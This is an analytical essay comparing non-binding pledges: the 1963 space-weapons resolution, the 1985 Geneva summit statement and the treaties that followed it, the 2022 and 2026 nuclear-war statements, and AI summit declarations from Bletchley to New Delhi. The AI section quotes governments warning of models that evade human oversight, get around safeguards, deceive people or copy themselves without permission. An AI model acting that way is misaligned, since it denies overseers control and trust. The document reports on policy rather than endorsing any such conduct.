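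The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 without a vote on 17 October 1963. *Question of general and complete disarmament (1963)*, as the resolution is titled, "welcomes the expressions" by the United States and the Soviet Union of their intention not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It then calls on all states to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or helping others to do so. The resolution recorded promises that the two countries had made in their own declarations, so it was not strictly a joint statement. Its effect was similar, however, because American and Soviet diplomats had worked on it together.

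Neither government relied on the other's word for its safety. A 1963 American policy paper, since published by the State Department, favoured restraint only "so long as the USSR refrains" as well. In August of that year, Kennedy had given top priority to Program 437, a nuclear-armed missile for destroying satellites, although it needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch. Program 922 would have sent interceptors close to foreign satellites, possibly with detectors for nuclear material, which could have provided a means of verification. It lost its funding as the Vietnam War strained the budget, and it never flew a test.

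### How the pledge became Article IV

The push for a treaty came more from the moon race than from worry about bombs in orbit. In early 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the moon, and American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before astronauts arrived. Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American negotiator, later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80% of the contents when talks opened in July. Buono attributes much of this agreement to the fact that both had copied earlier texts on space and Antarctica, sometimes word for word.

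The American draft applied only to celestial bodies, and the Soviet draft to space generally. The United States soon accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with its plans. The harder dispute was over inspections on the moon. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to other countries' installations, while the Soviet Union wanted visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet Union also demanded equal access to satellite-tracking stations in third countries. It eventually dropped this demand, and the United States accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

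Neither government insisted on inspecting satellites. Article XII of the treaty therefore gives countries no right to examine an object in Earth orbit. It lets them visit each other's stations on the moon, but no country had one at the time. Article IV forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space "in any other manner", a phrase taken from Resolution 1884. The Space Review points out that the 1963 statement was not legally binding. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes Article IV as turning the two declarations of intent into a legal ban.

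American, Soviet and British representatives signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it in April by 88 votes to 0. At the hearings, senators asked whether the United States could inspect other countries' satellites for nuclear weapons, and officials told them it could not. Cyrus Vance, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a few such weapons undetected. He defended the binding treaty with the same argument made in 1962, that so few weapons would not seriously threaten the United States.

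Two days before the treaty was signed, the Soviet military carried out its first fully successful test of a missile that entered a partial orbit and then dropped towards its target. The missile could approach the United States from the south and avoid the radars that faced north. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it clearly violated the ban in Article IV, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said it did not, because it never completed an orbit. The missiles tested carried no warheads, and Moscow ended the tests in 1971. Buono cites a 1991 Russian military report that attributes the slowdown, with no mention of international law as a cause, to America's lack of an efficient missile defence, which made a weapon that could get around one less useful.

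### What the 1963 pledge changed

The pledge's main effect was to create a shared baseline. The ban outlasted the leaders who had agreed to it, as both governments put it into a treaty after Kennedy had died and Nikita Khrushchev had lost power. In the 1966 negotiations, neither side reopened the question of whether to allow nuclear weapons in orbit. Both still accepted the rule when they argued over whether a particular weapon in the 1967 missile tests broke it.

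The 1963 pledge lowered expectations for verification. Before 1962, American policy was that a ban needed inspection. Afterwards, the American and Soviet governments assumed that each would rely on its own satellites, radars and spies, and they carried this assumption into the treaty. Rusk acknowledged in 1963 that "unforeseen events might make it desirable to have additional assurance". In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in space, and Vladimir Putin denied it. Porteous notes that the treaty provides no way to settle the matter. An unverified pledge was easier to obtain, but the two governments did not add inspections when technology improved.

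It is less clear that the pledge made either government more willing to accept a treaty. Mexico had submitted a draft treaty in June 1963, and the United States had neither supported nor opposed it. In 1966, the approaching moon landings gave the United States a new reason to negotiate. The pledge probably sped up the talks by supplying wording and removing a possible dispute. Without it, the Joint Chiefs would have had another chance to oppose the ban.

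Some historians doubt that the treaty mattered. Buono quotes Walter McDougall's verdict that as a way of making space a sanctuary it was "all show and no substance", and notes that many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed if weapons in space had been practical. This is the selection argument, and it has a lot of force here because neither side much wanted orbital bombs. But the Joint Chiefs had warned in 1962 that such weapons might soon compete with missiles launched from land and submarines, so not everyone at the time thought the two sides were giving up nothing. Hal Brands, whom Buono also cites, thinks the treaty helped create the conditions for later, more ambitious agreements.

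### What the Geneva statement contained

The 1985 statement followed a worse period in relations. In late 1983 NATO began deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, the American and Soviet governments agreed to open new talks on nuclear and space weapons. He and Reagan met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November. The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) describes a six-year pause in summits before that meeting.

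Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) is best known for the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both governments had already expressed this opinion. Reagan had been saying it in speeches since 1982, and Leonid Brezhnev had said in 1981 that it was madness to count on winning a nuclear war. Soviet readers could still take some reassurance from seeing Reagan's name on the statement, because members of his administration had talked in its early years about prevailing in such a war.

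The two countries also promised that they "will not seek to achieve military superiority". The statement did not define superiority, which left the promise too vague to settle whether either country had broken it. Soviet leaders thought Reagan was seeking superiority through the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Reagan thought SDI would make everyone safer. The statement acknowledged "serious differences" on critical issues but did not mention SDI by name. Six months after the statement, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits in SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on strategic weapons. He blamed Soviet violations. The United States exceeded the limits in November 1986.

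On nuclear arms, the leaders agreed to accelerate the existing talks and called for early progress where there was common ground, naming "the principle of 50% reductions" in the two arsenals, "appropriately applied", and "the idea of an interim INF agreement". The qualifications hid disagreements, including one over which weapons to count. The Soviet side wanted to count every weapon that could reach the other's territory, including American aircraft and missiles based in Europe, while Washington wanted to count only long-range systems. An "interim" INF agreement could leave some missiles in place. The statement also said the two sides would agree on "effective measures for verification" while they negotiated these agreements, but it did not mention on-site inspection.

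Several other clauses referred to work already under way. The two sides would have experts study centres for reducing nuclear risk. They wanted an early conclusion to the Stockholm conference on military confidence-building in Europe, a verifiable ban on chemical weapons, and results from the long-running Vienna talks on troop reductions. They also agreed that each leader would visit the other's country. Most of the security clauses committed the governments to talk rather than to disarm, but they named particular negotiations with their own delegations and proposals, so an outsider could later check what became of each one.

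### From the clauses to agreements

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In the first of three stages, the superpowers would halve the weapons that could reach each other's territory and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He made this conditional on both countries renouncing space weapons, which meant the United States giving up SDI. He also accepted on-site inspection. Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan liked the goal. In his memoir *Turmoil and Triumph*, Secretary of State George Shultz recalls Reagan asking why wait until the end of the century.

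According to Soviet participants, the General Staff had begun drafting the nuclear abolition plan behind the proposal before the Geneva summit, so the Geneva statement cannot explain why the plan existed. Geneva probably did affect Gorbachev's decision to use the plan, and when he used it. Some of the General Staff's officers expected the West to refuse, and Gorbachev may have taken the plan more seriously than they did.

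The first clear result came from the Stockholm conference, where 35 countries agreed in September 1986 to announce military activities in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, normally 42 days ahead. A country that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other country could not refuse, though it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, and it had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. Moscow had long treated such inspections as espionage, but it sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Stockholm to announce that it would accept them. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The Stockholm Document was politically but not legally binding, yet it introduced on-site inspections on Soviet territory before any nuclear arms treaty did.

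In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik. They came close to agreeing to cut strategic forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side. They would also have removed their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and kept 100 warheads each elsewhere. At one point they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. Neither could use the Geneva statement to settle the dispute, because the statement had left it open.

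American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea of risk reduction centres since the early 1980s. After the summit, experts studied the idea as the leaders had promised, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to open a centre in Washington and another in Moscow. The centres exchanged routine notices between the governments, first about missile launches and later about inspections as well, while the leaders kept the hotline. The clause on the centres had the most traceable effect of any in the statement, and it did not require either side to give up a weapon.

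The INF talks recovered after Reykjavik because Gorbachev announced on 28 February 1987 that he would no longer require an agreement on SDI to sign one on intermediate-range missiles. In July he agreed to eliminate these missiles worldwide, along with shorter-range ones. The interim agreement mentioned in the Geneva statement had become a complete ban. The idea behind the ban was older than the statement, since Reagan had proposed in 1981 to cancel NATO's planned deployment if Moscow scrapped its missiles.

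Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors counted the declared missiles and watched their destruction. For 13 years they could also return at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. Its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so without inspectors at the gate Moscow could have passed off new SS-20s as SS-25s.

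The United States also changed its verification demands during these negotiations. It had asked for the right to inspect suspect sites anywhere and at any time. When the Soviet Union showed that it was ready to accept, American intelligence agencies and defence companies began to worry about Soviet inspectors visiting their own facilities, and the United States narrowed its demand in August 1987. This suggests that some of its earlier demands for inspection had been easy to make because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

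Other clauses took longer or failed. START, the strategic arms treaty the two countries signed in 1991, used the Reykjavik limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, although its counting rules allowed more actual warheads. A chemical weapons convention opened for signature in 1993. The Vienna talks on troop reductions ended in 1989 without an agreement, and a new negotiation replaced them. The leaders had endorsed those talks at Geneva too, so their endorsement was not enough to ensure success.

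### What caused the INF Treaty

NATO's missiles gave Moscow a strong reason to want a deal. The Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Gorbachev compared it to a pistol held to his country's head. Without the deployment, NATO would have had no comparable missiles to trade for the SS-20s. But the missiles began arriving in 1983, and the Soviet Union first responded by leaving the talks. The deployment therefore explains what the treaty covered better than it explains why Moscow accepted it in 1987.

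Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline left Soviet leaders with few alternatives to retreat. Notes of a meeting before Reykjavik, reprinted in Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2016), give this argument some support. Gorbachev warned at the meeting that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Robert English replied to Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002 that other Soviet politicians faced the same economy and would have responded differently. Intermediate-range missiles were also a small part of Soviet military spending, so destroying them could save little money directly. Economic weakness gave Gorbachev a motive to reduce tension but did not determine the terms.

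Gorbachev's own views seem to have mattered more. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race because he believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed. A leader who believed this could give up more missiles than his rival and admit foreign inspectors, and Gorbachev later did both. He had also been in contact with scientists who favoured disarmament. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista shows how they helped arrange for American researchers to monitor a Soviet nuclear test site in the summer of 1986.

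The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 may have reinforced this change. Gorbachev said on television in May that the accident showed what nuclear war would mean, and the government's initial silence had discredited official secrecy at home and abroad. But he had already accepted on-site inspection in principle in January. Chernobyl better explains how quickly the military accepted inspections at Stockholm than why the policy first changed.

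Reagan had his own reasons to want an agreement. He disliked nuclear weapons more than most of his advisers did, and he needed a success after the Iran-Contra scandal broke in November 1986. He also could not easily refuse once the Soviets accepted zero, because he had proposed it himself in 1981. That American negotiating position, announced four years before the Geneva statement, was therefore the public commitment that constrained him.

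The statement may have influenced how each leader saw the other. Just after the summit, Chernyaev wrote that the arms race continued but that both sides were coming closer to recognising that neither would start a war. An unenforceable text could affect bargaining by changing beliefs in this way. But the leaders had also spent more than 15 hours in meetings, according to Reagan's *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (1985), and Chernyaev's entry does not separate the effect of the statement from that of the conversations. The Gorbachev Foundation calls the statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War, but it has reason to rate the statement highly because Gorbachev founded it.

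In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles rejecting attempts to gain unilateral advantage at the other's expense. Each government soon accused the other of seeking such an advantage, and by the end of the decade the relationship had broken down. The wording was as high-minded as that of the 1985 statement, which was more consequential because Soviet policy changed. Without Gorbachev, the 1985 statement would probably have achieved little.

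The sentence about nuclear war succeeded in shaping shared beliefs. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated it in their joint statement at Washington in December 1987, and later leaders returned to it in 2022 and 2026. The promise not to seek superiority never became as clear a baseline, because the two sides could not agree on what SDI was for.

Expectations about verification changed far more after 1985 than after 1963. Within three years of the Geneva summit, the Soviet Union went from resisting inspectors to admitting them to missile bases and letting them be stationed outside a factory. Gorbachev made this concession himself, and the Geneva clause on verification helped only slightly. The clause confirmed that any agreement would have to include effective checks, which was already the American position, and left negotiators to design them.

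The evidence on willingness to negotiate is mixed. Talks had begun eight months before the summit, and the decision that saved the INF agreement came in February 1987. Participants' memoirs give much more attention to Reykjavik and to that decision than to the wording of the 1985 statement. The most useful clause may have been the one in which Gorbachev accepted an invitation to the United States. He refused to set a date during 1986 without the prospect of a substantial agreement, and he proposed the Reykjavik meeting as a way to reach one. He went to Washington in December 1987 to sign the INF Treaty.

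## The same nuclear sentence repeated in 2022 and 2026

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the 1985 sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 2021. The leaders of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) issued it together on 3 January 2022, and Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin did so in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. No treaty has followed the 2022 or 2026 statement, and nuclear arms control declined sharply after the 2022 one. Since the sentence was the same each time, the contrast with 1985 suggests how much depended on the clauses around it.

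### What the three texts name

A promise to negotiate is easier for outsiders to check if it names a forum for the talks, a date, the limits under discussion and a means of verification.

| | Geneva, 1985 | Five powers, 2022 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forum** | The nuclear and space talks already under way, and several other negotiations | None of its own | None |
| **Date** | No deadline, but a call for "early progress" and an exchange of visits | None | None |
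| **Limits** | 50% cuts, "appropriately applied", and an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles | None new | None |
| **Verification** | "Effective measures", which negotiators would work out | None of its own | None |

The 2022 text, which appears in Bulgarian in 24 Chasa's *Съвместна декларация на петте ядрени сили за предотвратяване на ядрена война*, consists mostly of principles. The five governments said their foremost responsibilities were to avoid war between nuclear-armed states and to reduce strategic risks. They said nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and stressed the importance of complying with existing arms control agreements. They also restated their duty under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and repeated earlier assurances that they did not target their weapons at each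 other. Outsiders cannot check that last assurance, and a crew can retarget a missile within minutes.

The Shenzhen declaration covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, and ends with two sentences on nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI, which Trump and Xi discussed separately. All three governments published the declaration. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), their versions differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries.

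The Russian and English versions also differ slightly. In the Russian, which Interfax's *Текст* (2026) printed in full, a nuclear war must never be "unleashed", while the English uses "fought". A government that believed its enemy had started a nuclear war could fight on without contradicting the Russian wording. There is no sign that any government has relied on this difference.

### After the 2022 statement

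The five governments had prepared their statement for an NPT review conference due to open in New York that week, but the pandemic delayed the conference to August. When they issued the statement, Russia had massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine. In December it had published a draft treaty that would have required the United States to prevent NATO from expanding further east, and the draft's preamble contained the same sentence about nuclear war. Russia and the United States agreed on that sentence but disagreed about almost everything else in the draft.

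Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 52 days after the statement. The invasion did not contradict the sentence, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia attacked with conventional ones. The clause on the purposes of nuclear weapons was more relevant. On the first day Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. Western governments thought he was using nuclear weapons to shield an act of aggression, but Moscow could describe the same threats as deterring NATO. The statement did not define aggression, so each side could claim to be following it.

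New START, the American-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, broke down over the next four years. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The State Department declared in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with the treaty. The next month Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. Washington later withheld its own treaty data in response.

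In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments reached no agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in half a century, as Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026) points out.

Russia's conduct is hard to reconcile with the 2022 clause on complying with arms control agreements. That clause could be used to judge it only because New START spelled out what compliance required, and no comparable text did so for the sentence about nuclear war.

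The United States and China opened new talks in November 2023, when officials met for what Beijing called "consultations" on arms control. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), the United States pushed for more openness about China's arsenal, and the talks reportedly made little progress. China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, much as it had halted climate talks two years earlier.

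### Holding Russia to the sentence

Governments can still cite a joint statement during a crisis it failed to prevent. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France called on Russia to recommit to the principles of the January statement. Russia maintained that it had never abandoned them. Putin told the NPT conference that month that a nuclear war could have no winners, and in November his foreign ministry formally reaffirmed the statement.

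Russia could repeat the sentence without conceding much because the wording rejects nuclear war but not nuclear threats. A government can even argue that its threats are meant to prevent war. Russia's critics therefore needed stronger wording, and they got some at the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022. The leaders' declaration, which Russia accepted, called the "use or threat of use of nuclear weapons" inadmissible. That sentence did not name Russia, which probably made it easier for Moscow to accept.

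China's view mattered a great deal because Russia had come to depend on Chinese trade. In early November, Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should oppose both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Ten days later, according to the American readout of their meeting in Bali, Xi and Biden repeated the sentence about nuclear war and opposed nuclear use or threats in Ukraine. The Chinese readout left this out. Washington had used the sentence to warn Russia, but the next day China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met his Russian counterpart and praised Moscow for reaffirming that a nuclear war must never be fought, calling its attitude rational and responsible.

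In March 2023 Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in a joint declaration of their own. They also accused the United States of undermining global security, as TV3's *Rusija ir Kinija paskelbė bendrą deklaraciją, kurioje kritikuoja JAV ir NATO* reports, and urged nuclear powers not to deploy their weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that he would station Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus.

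There is some evidence that foreign disapproval influenced Moscow. William Burns, then CIA director, said in December 2022 that concerns raised by Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were affecting the Russians. But American officials had also privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if it used a nuclear weapon, and the front lines soon stabilised, so Russia had less reason to consider using one. Even if Xi's remarks were decisive, the most useful ones were about threats, which the 1985 sentence does not cover.

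### The dialogue promised in Shenzhen

Trump wanted the Shenzhen summit to lead to talks on reducing nuclear arsenals. China had rejected three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia since 2019, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) puts the three countries' combined total at about 11,000 warheads, and Eurasia Review puts China's at about 600. The Pentagon expects China to reach 1,000 by the end of the decade, which is why Washington wants it included in any successor to New START.

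Beijing's position did not visibly change before the summit. Its foreign ministry said in October that asking China to join such negotiations was unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ и Китай обсъдиха възможна среща на Тръмп, Си и Путин* (2026). When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wang Yi spoke in early November, they agreed, according to the American account, that leader-level talks on nuclear disarmament were important. The Chinese account did not mention the subject.

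At the summit, Xi called for governments to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune traces this wording to a 1999 appeal by Jiang Zemin, one of Xi's predecessors. Like general and complete disarmament in the 1960s, the goal requires nothing of China now. In the nearer term, China proposes that the five permanent Security Council members promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which critics call unenforceable.

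The leaders settled on a promise of "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. China could accept this without giving up its objection to limits, because reducing risks need not involve reducing warheads. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, observes that the text does not specify when the talks will start, where, or at what level. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, Xi also urged the three countries at the meeting to set up mechanisms for preventing and managing crises. The declaration does not include this idea, so China may have been ready for somewhat more than it contains.

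Putin played the declaration down, telling reporters that it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. No politically binding text can force compliance, but a leader who says so on the day makes it less embarrassing to break the promise later. Life.ru's *«Настраивает на позитивный лад»* also quotes him as saying that agreements are better than none even if they are not fully carried out. That remark may not refer to the declaration, because Profil's *Путин подвел итоги встречи с Трампом и Си Цзиньпином* connects it to agreements between Moscow and Washington.

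According to an analysis in *Responsible Statecraft*, summarised in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, Beijing has become more willing to discuss nuclear risks in a dedicated three-way format. However, *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, reports, citing the journal *Arms Control Today*, that the United States and China had held three or more meetings of their own earlier in 2026, alongside talks among the five nuclear powers, and that Washington had asked for more notice of missile tests. If this is right, the declaration mainly raised an existing conversation to the level of leaders and added Russia to it.

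Arms control specialists gave the declaration a cautious welcome. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, called the reaffirmed sentence "positive" but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." Eurasia Review is more favourable and cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that called the promised dialogue a reasonable first step towards stability. All three countries are still upgrading and expanding their arsenals, according to The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race*.

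The dialogue could start with modest steps. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to notify each other of missile launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, and China voluntarily notified the United States of long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open its own version of the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the link between those centres to reassure the Kremlin that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia.

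A more ambitious option is for all three countries to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so the limit would constrain it little. But the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

Wang Yi said after the summit that the three governments would keep coordinating at the working level. None of them appears to have named negotiators or set a date in the days that followed. Eurasia Review proposes December's G20 summit in Miami as a test of whether they will.

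### The sentence and the clauses around it

Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 declaration with helping to create the conditions for the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles. The 2022 statement had the same sentence and more signatories, yet Russia suspended New START within 14 months. Something other than the sentence must therefore account for most of the difference in outcomes.

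One possible explanation is that the clauses surrounding the sentence in 1985 were specific enough to check, whereas the Shenzhen promise is so vague that it is hard to break. The three governments could keep it by sending junior officials to a single meeting. It also sets no date, so they could go years without meeting and still say that they intended to.

The 1985 clauses were specific partly because negotiators were already meeting in Geneva, with rival proposals that a communiqué could mention. In 2026 there was no three-way negotiation to endorse, and China did not want one on limits. The governments' unwillingness to negotiate may therefore have caused the thin text, rather than the other way round. The failure of the Vienna talks also showed that naming a forum is not enough. With only three texts, and with Gorbachev's change of policy behind the treaties that followed one of them,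 the comparison cannot show that better clauses would have produced a better result in 2022 or 2026.

A government reveals little by repeating the sentence. Russia endorsed it before invading Ukraine, while threatening NATO, and after letting inspections lapse. The sentence is a durable shared baseline that none of the five governments has disowned, but a government can accept it without expecting to limit its weapons or show them to anyone. "AI must remain under human control" could become just as durable and undemanding, with each government quoting it to criticise the other's companies.

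A clause is more informative when one side hesitates to accept it. Xi readily repeated the nuclear sentence in Shenzhen but still avoided any commitment to discuss limits. Washington would learn more about what China is prepared to do from even a small step, such as an agreement to give notice of missile tests, than from another repetition of the sentence.

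## AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023–2026

Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each produced a declaration that created no legal duties. At the first, the United States, China and 26 other countries warned of "issues of control" and catastrophic harm. This was governments' first joint warning about control of frontier AI, and it had dropped out of the summit texts within 15 months, whereas the sentence on nuclear war has lasted four decades. The declaration from the last summit, by 87 countries including the United States and China, mentioned neither issues of control nor catastrophic harm.

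### The passage on control

Rishi Sunak's government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments said that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. They added that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

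In this passage, the governments gave their opinion about a danger. They did not declare that people must stay in control of AI or define an "issue of control", so the term might cover even a chatbot that ignored an instruction. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about how they would monitor harmful capabilities. The declaration did distinguish misuse from issues of control, and both the United States and China accepted that distinction.

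South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, and it produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a short declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The United States was one of the ten, but China was not. The wording on control is in the AI Seoul Summit's longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley text but not this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

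The ministers were much more precise. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and listed ways this might happen: getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models" and named the capacity for meaningful human oversight as a safeguard. This wording comes close to defining loss of control, though the ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe".

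Most of this had disappeared by the Paris summit of February 2025. In the copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories said they wanted AI to be "safe", "ethical" and "human-centric", among other things, but did not mention control, severe risk or catastrophic harm. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Most of the new material concerned access to AI, energy use, jobs and market concentration. The signatories were 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. They included China, which thus praised the Seoul summit although it had not joined that summit's ministerial statement. The United States and Britain did not sign.

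Both signed on again for the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February. The copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, including China and Russia, as well as the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 endorsers. The text does not contain the word "safety", while the word "voluntary" appears ten times. At Bletchley, governments had called deepening their understanding of the risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without naming any harm.

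| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| **United States** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **China** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Wording on control** | "Issues of control" | Evading human oversight | None | None |
| **Worst harm named** | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | None | None |
| **Thresholds for severe risk** | None | Plan to develop proposals | None | None |

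The United States and China have never both endorsed a summit text that describes how people might lose control of AI. Both endorsed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which addresses the subject only vaguely, and the New Delhi text, which omits it.

### Why the wording disappeared

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states nine days before participants adopted the New Delhi declaration, already has the same passage on security. Last-minute bargaining in New Delhi therefore does not explain the passage's wording. The draft was a revised version, so a government may have removed stronger wording earlier, but the draft does not show whether one did.

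The choice of host is a better explanation. Each host sets the theme and circulates the first draft. Sunak called his summit specifically to discuss frontier risks, while France wanted to attract investment and promote open models. India, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), "widened the lens" to economic growth and development. The article describes Paris as one of the earlier summits that emphasised frontier risks, but the Paris text barely supports this.

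At least 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries endorsed the New Delhi text, with only Nigeria and Türkiye missing from the embassy's list. Nearly all the governments that accepted a warning about control in 2023 were therefore willing, less than three years later, to endorse a text without one. A larger group of signatories might be expected to agree on less, and some governments may also have thought that the subject belonged elsewhere, or that a broad declaration on development was worth having for its own sake.

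American policy had also changed. Donald Trump's administration opposed international rules on AI, but it could endorse a text in New Delhi that promised respect for national sovereignty and imposed no obligations on American companies. It might have refused a text with the Seoul wording, although the available drafts do not show that anyone offered it one.

### What Seoul asked governments to do about severe risk

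The Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A model might cross a threshold if it could give a terrorist group meaningful help in making a chemical weapon, or spread to other computers without permission. The ministers also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the Paris summit.

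An "ambition" is a weak commitment, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made it sound stronger by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ambition clause was still the most useful in the four texts for judging later conduct, because it named a task and a date.

Governments do not appear to have produced the joint proposal on thresholds promised at Seoul in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the work of proposing them. China had not made the Seoul promise, and the United States had changed administrations three weeks before the Paris summit.

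AI companies did more at Seoul, where 16 of them, including China's Zhipu, separately promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Several of the largest, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. Rival governments could read these documents but gained no way to verify them.

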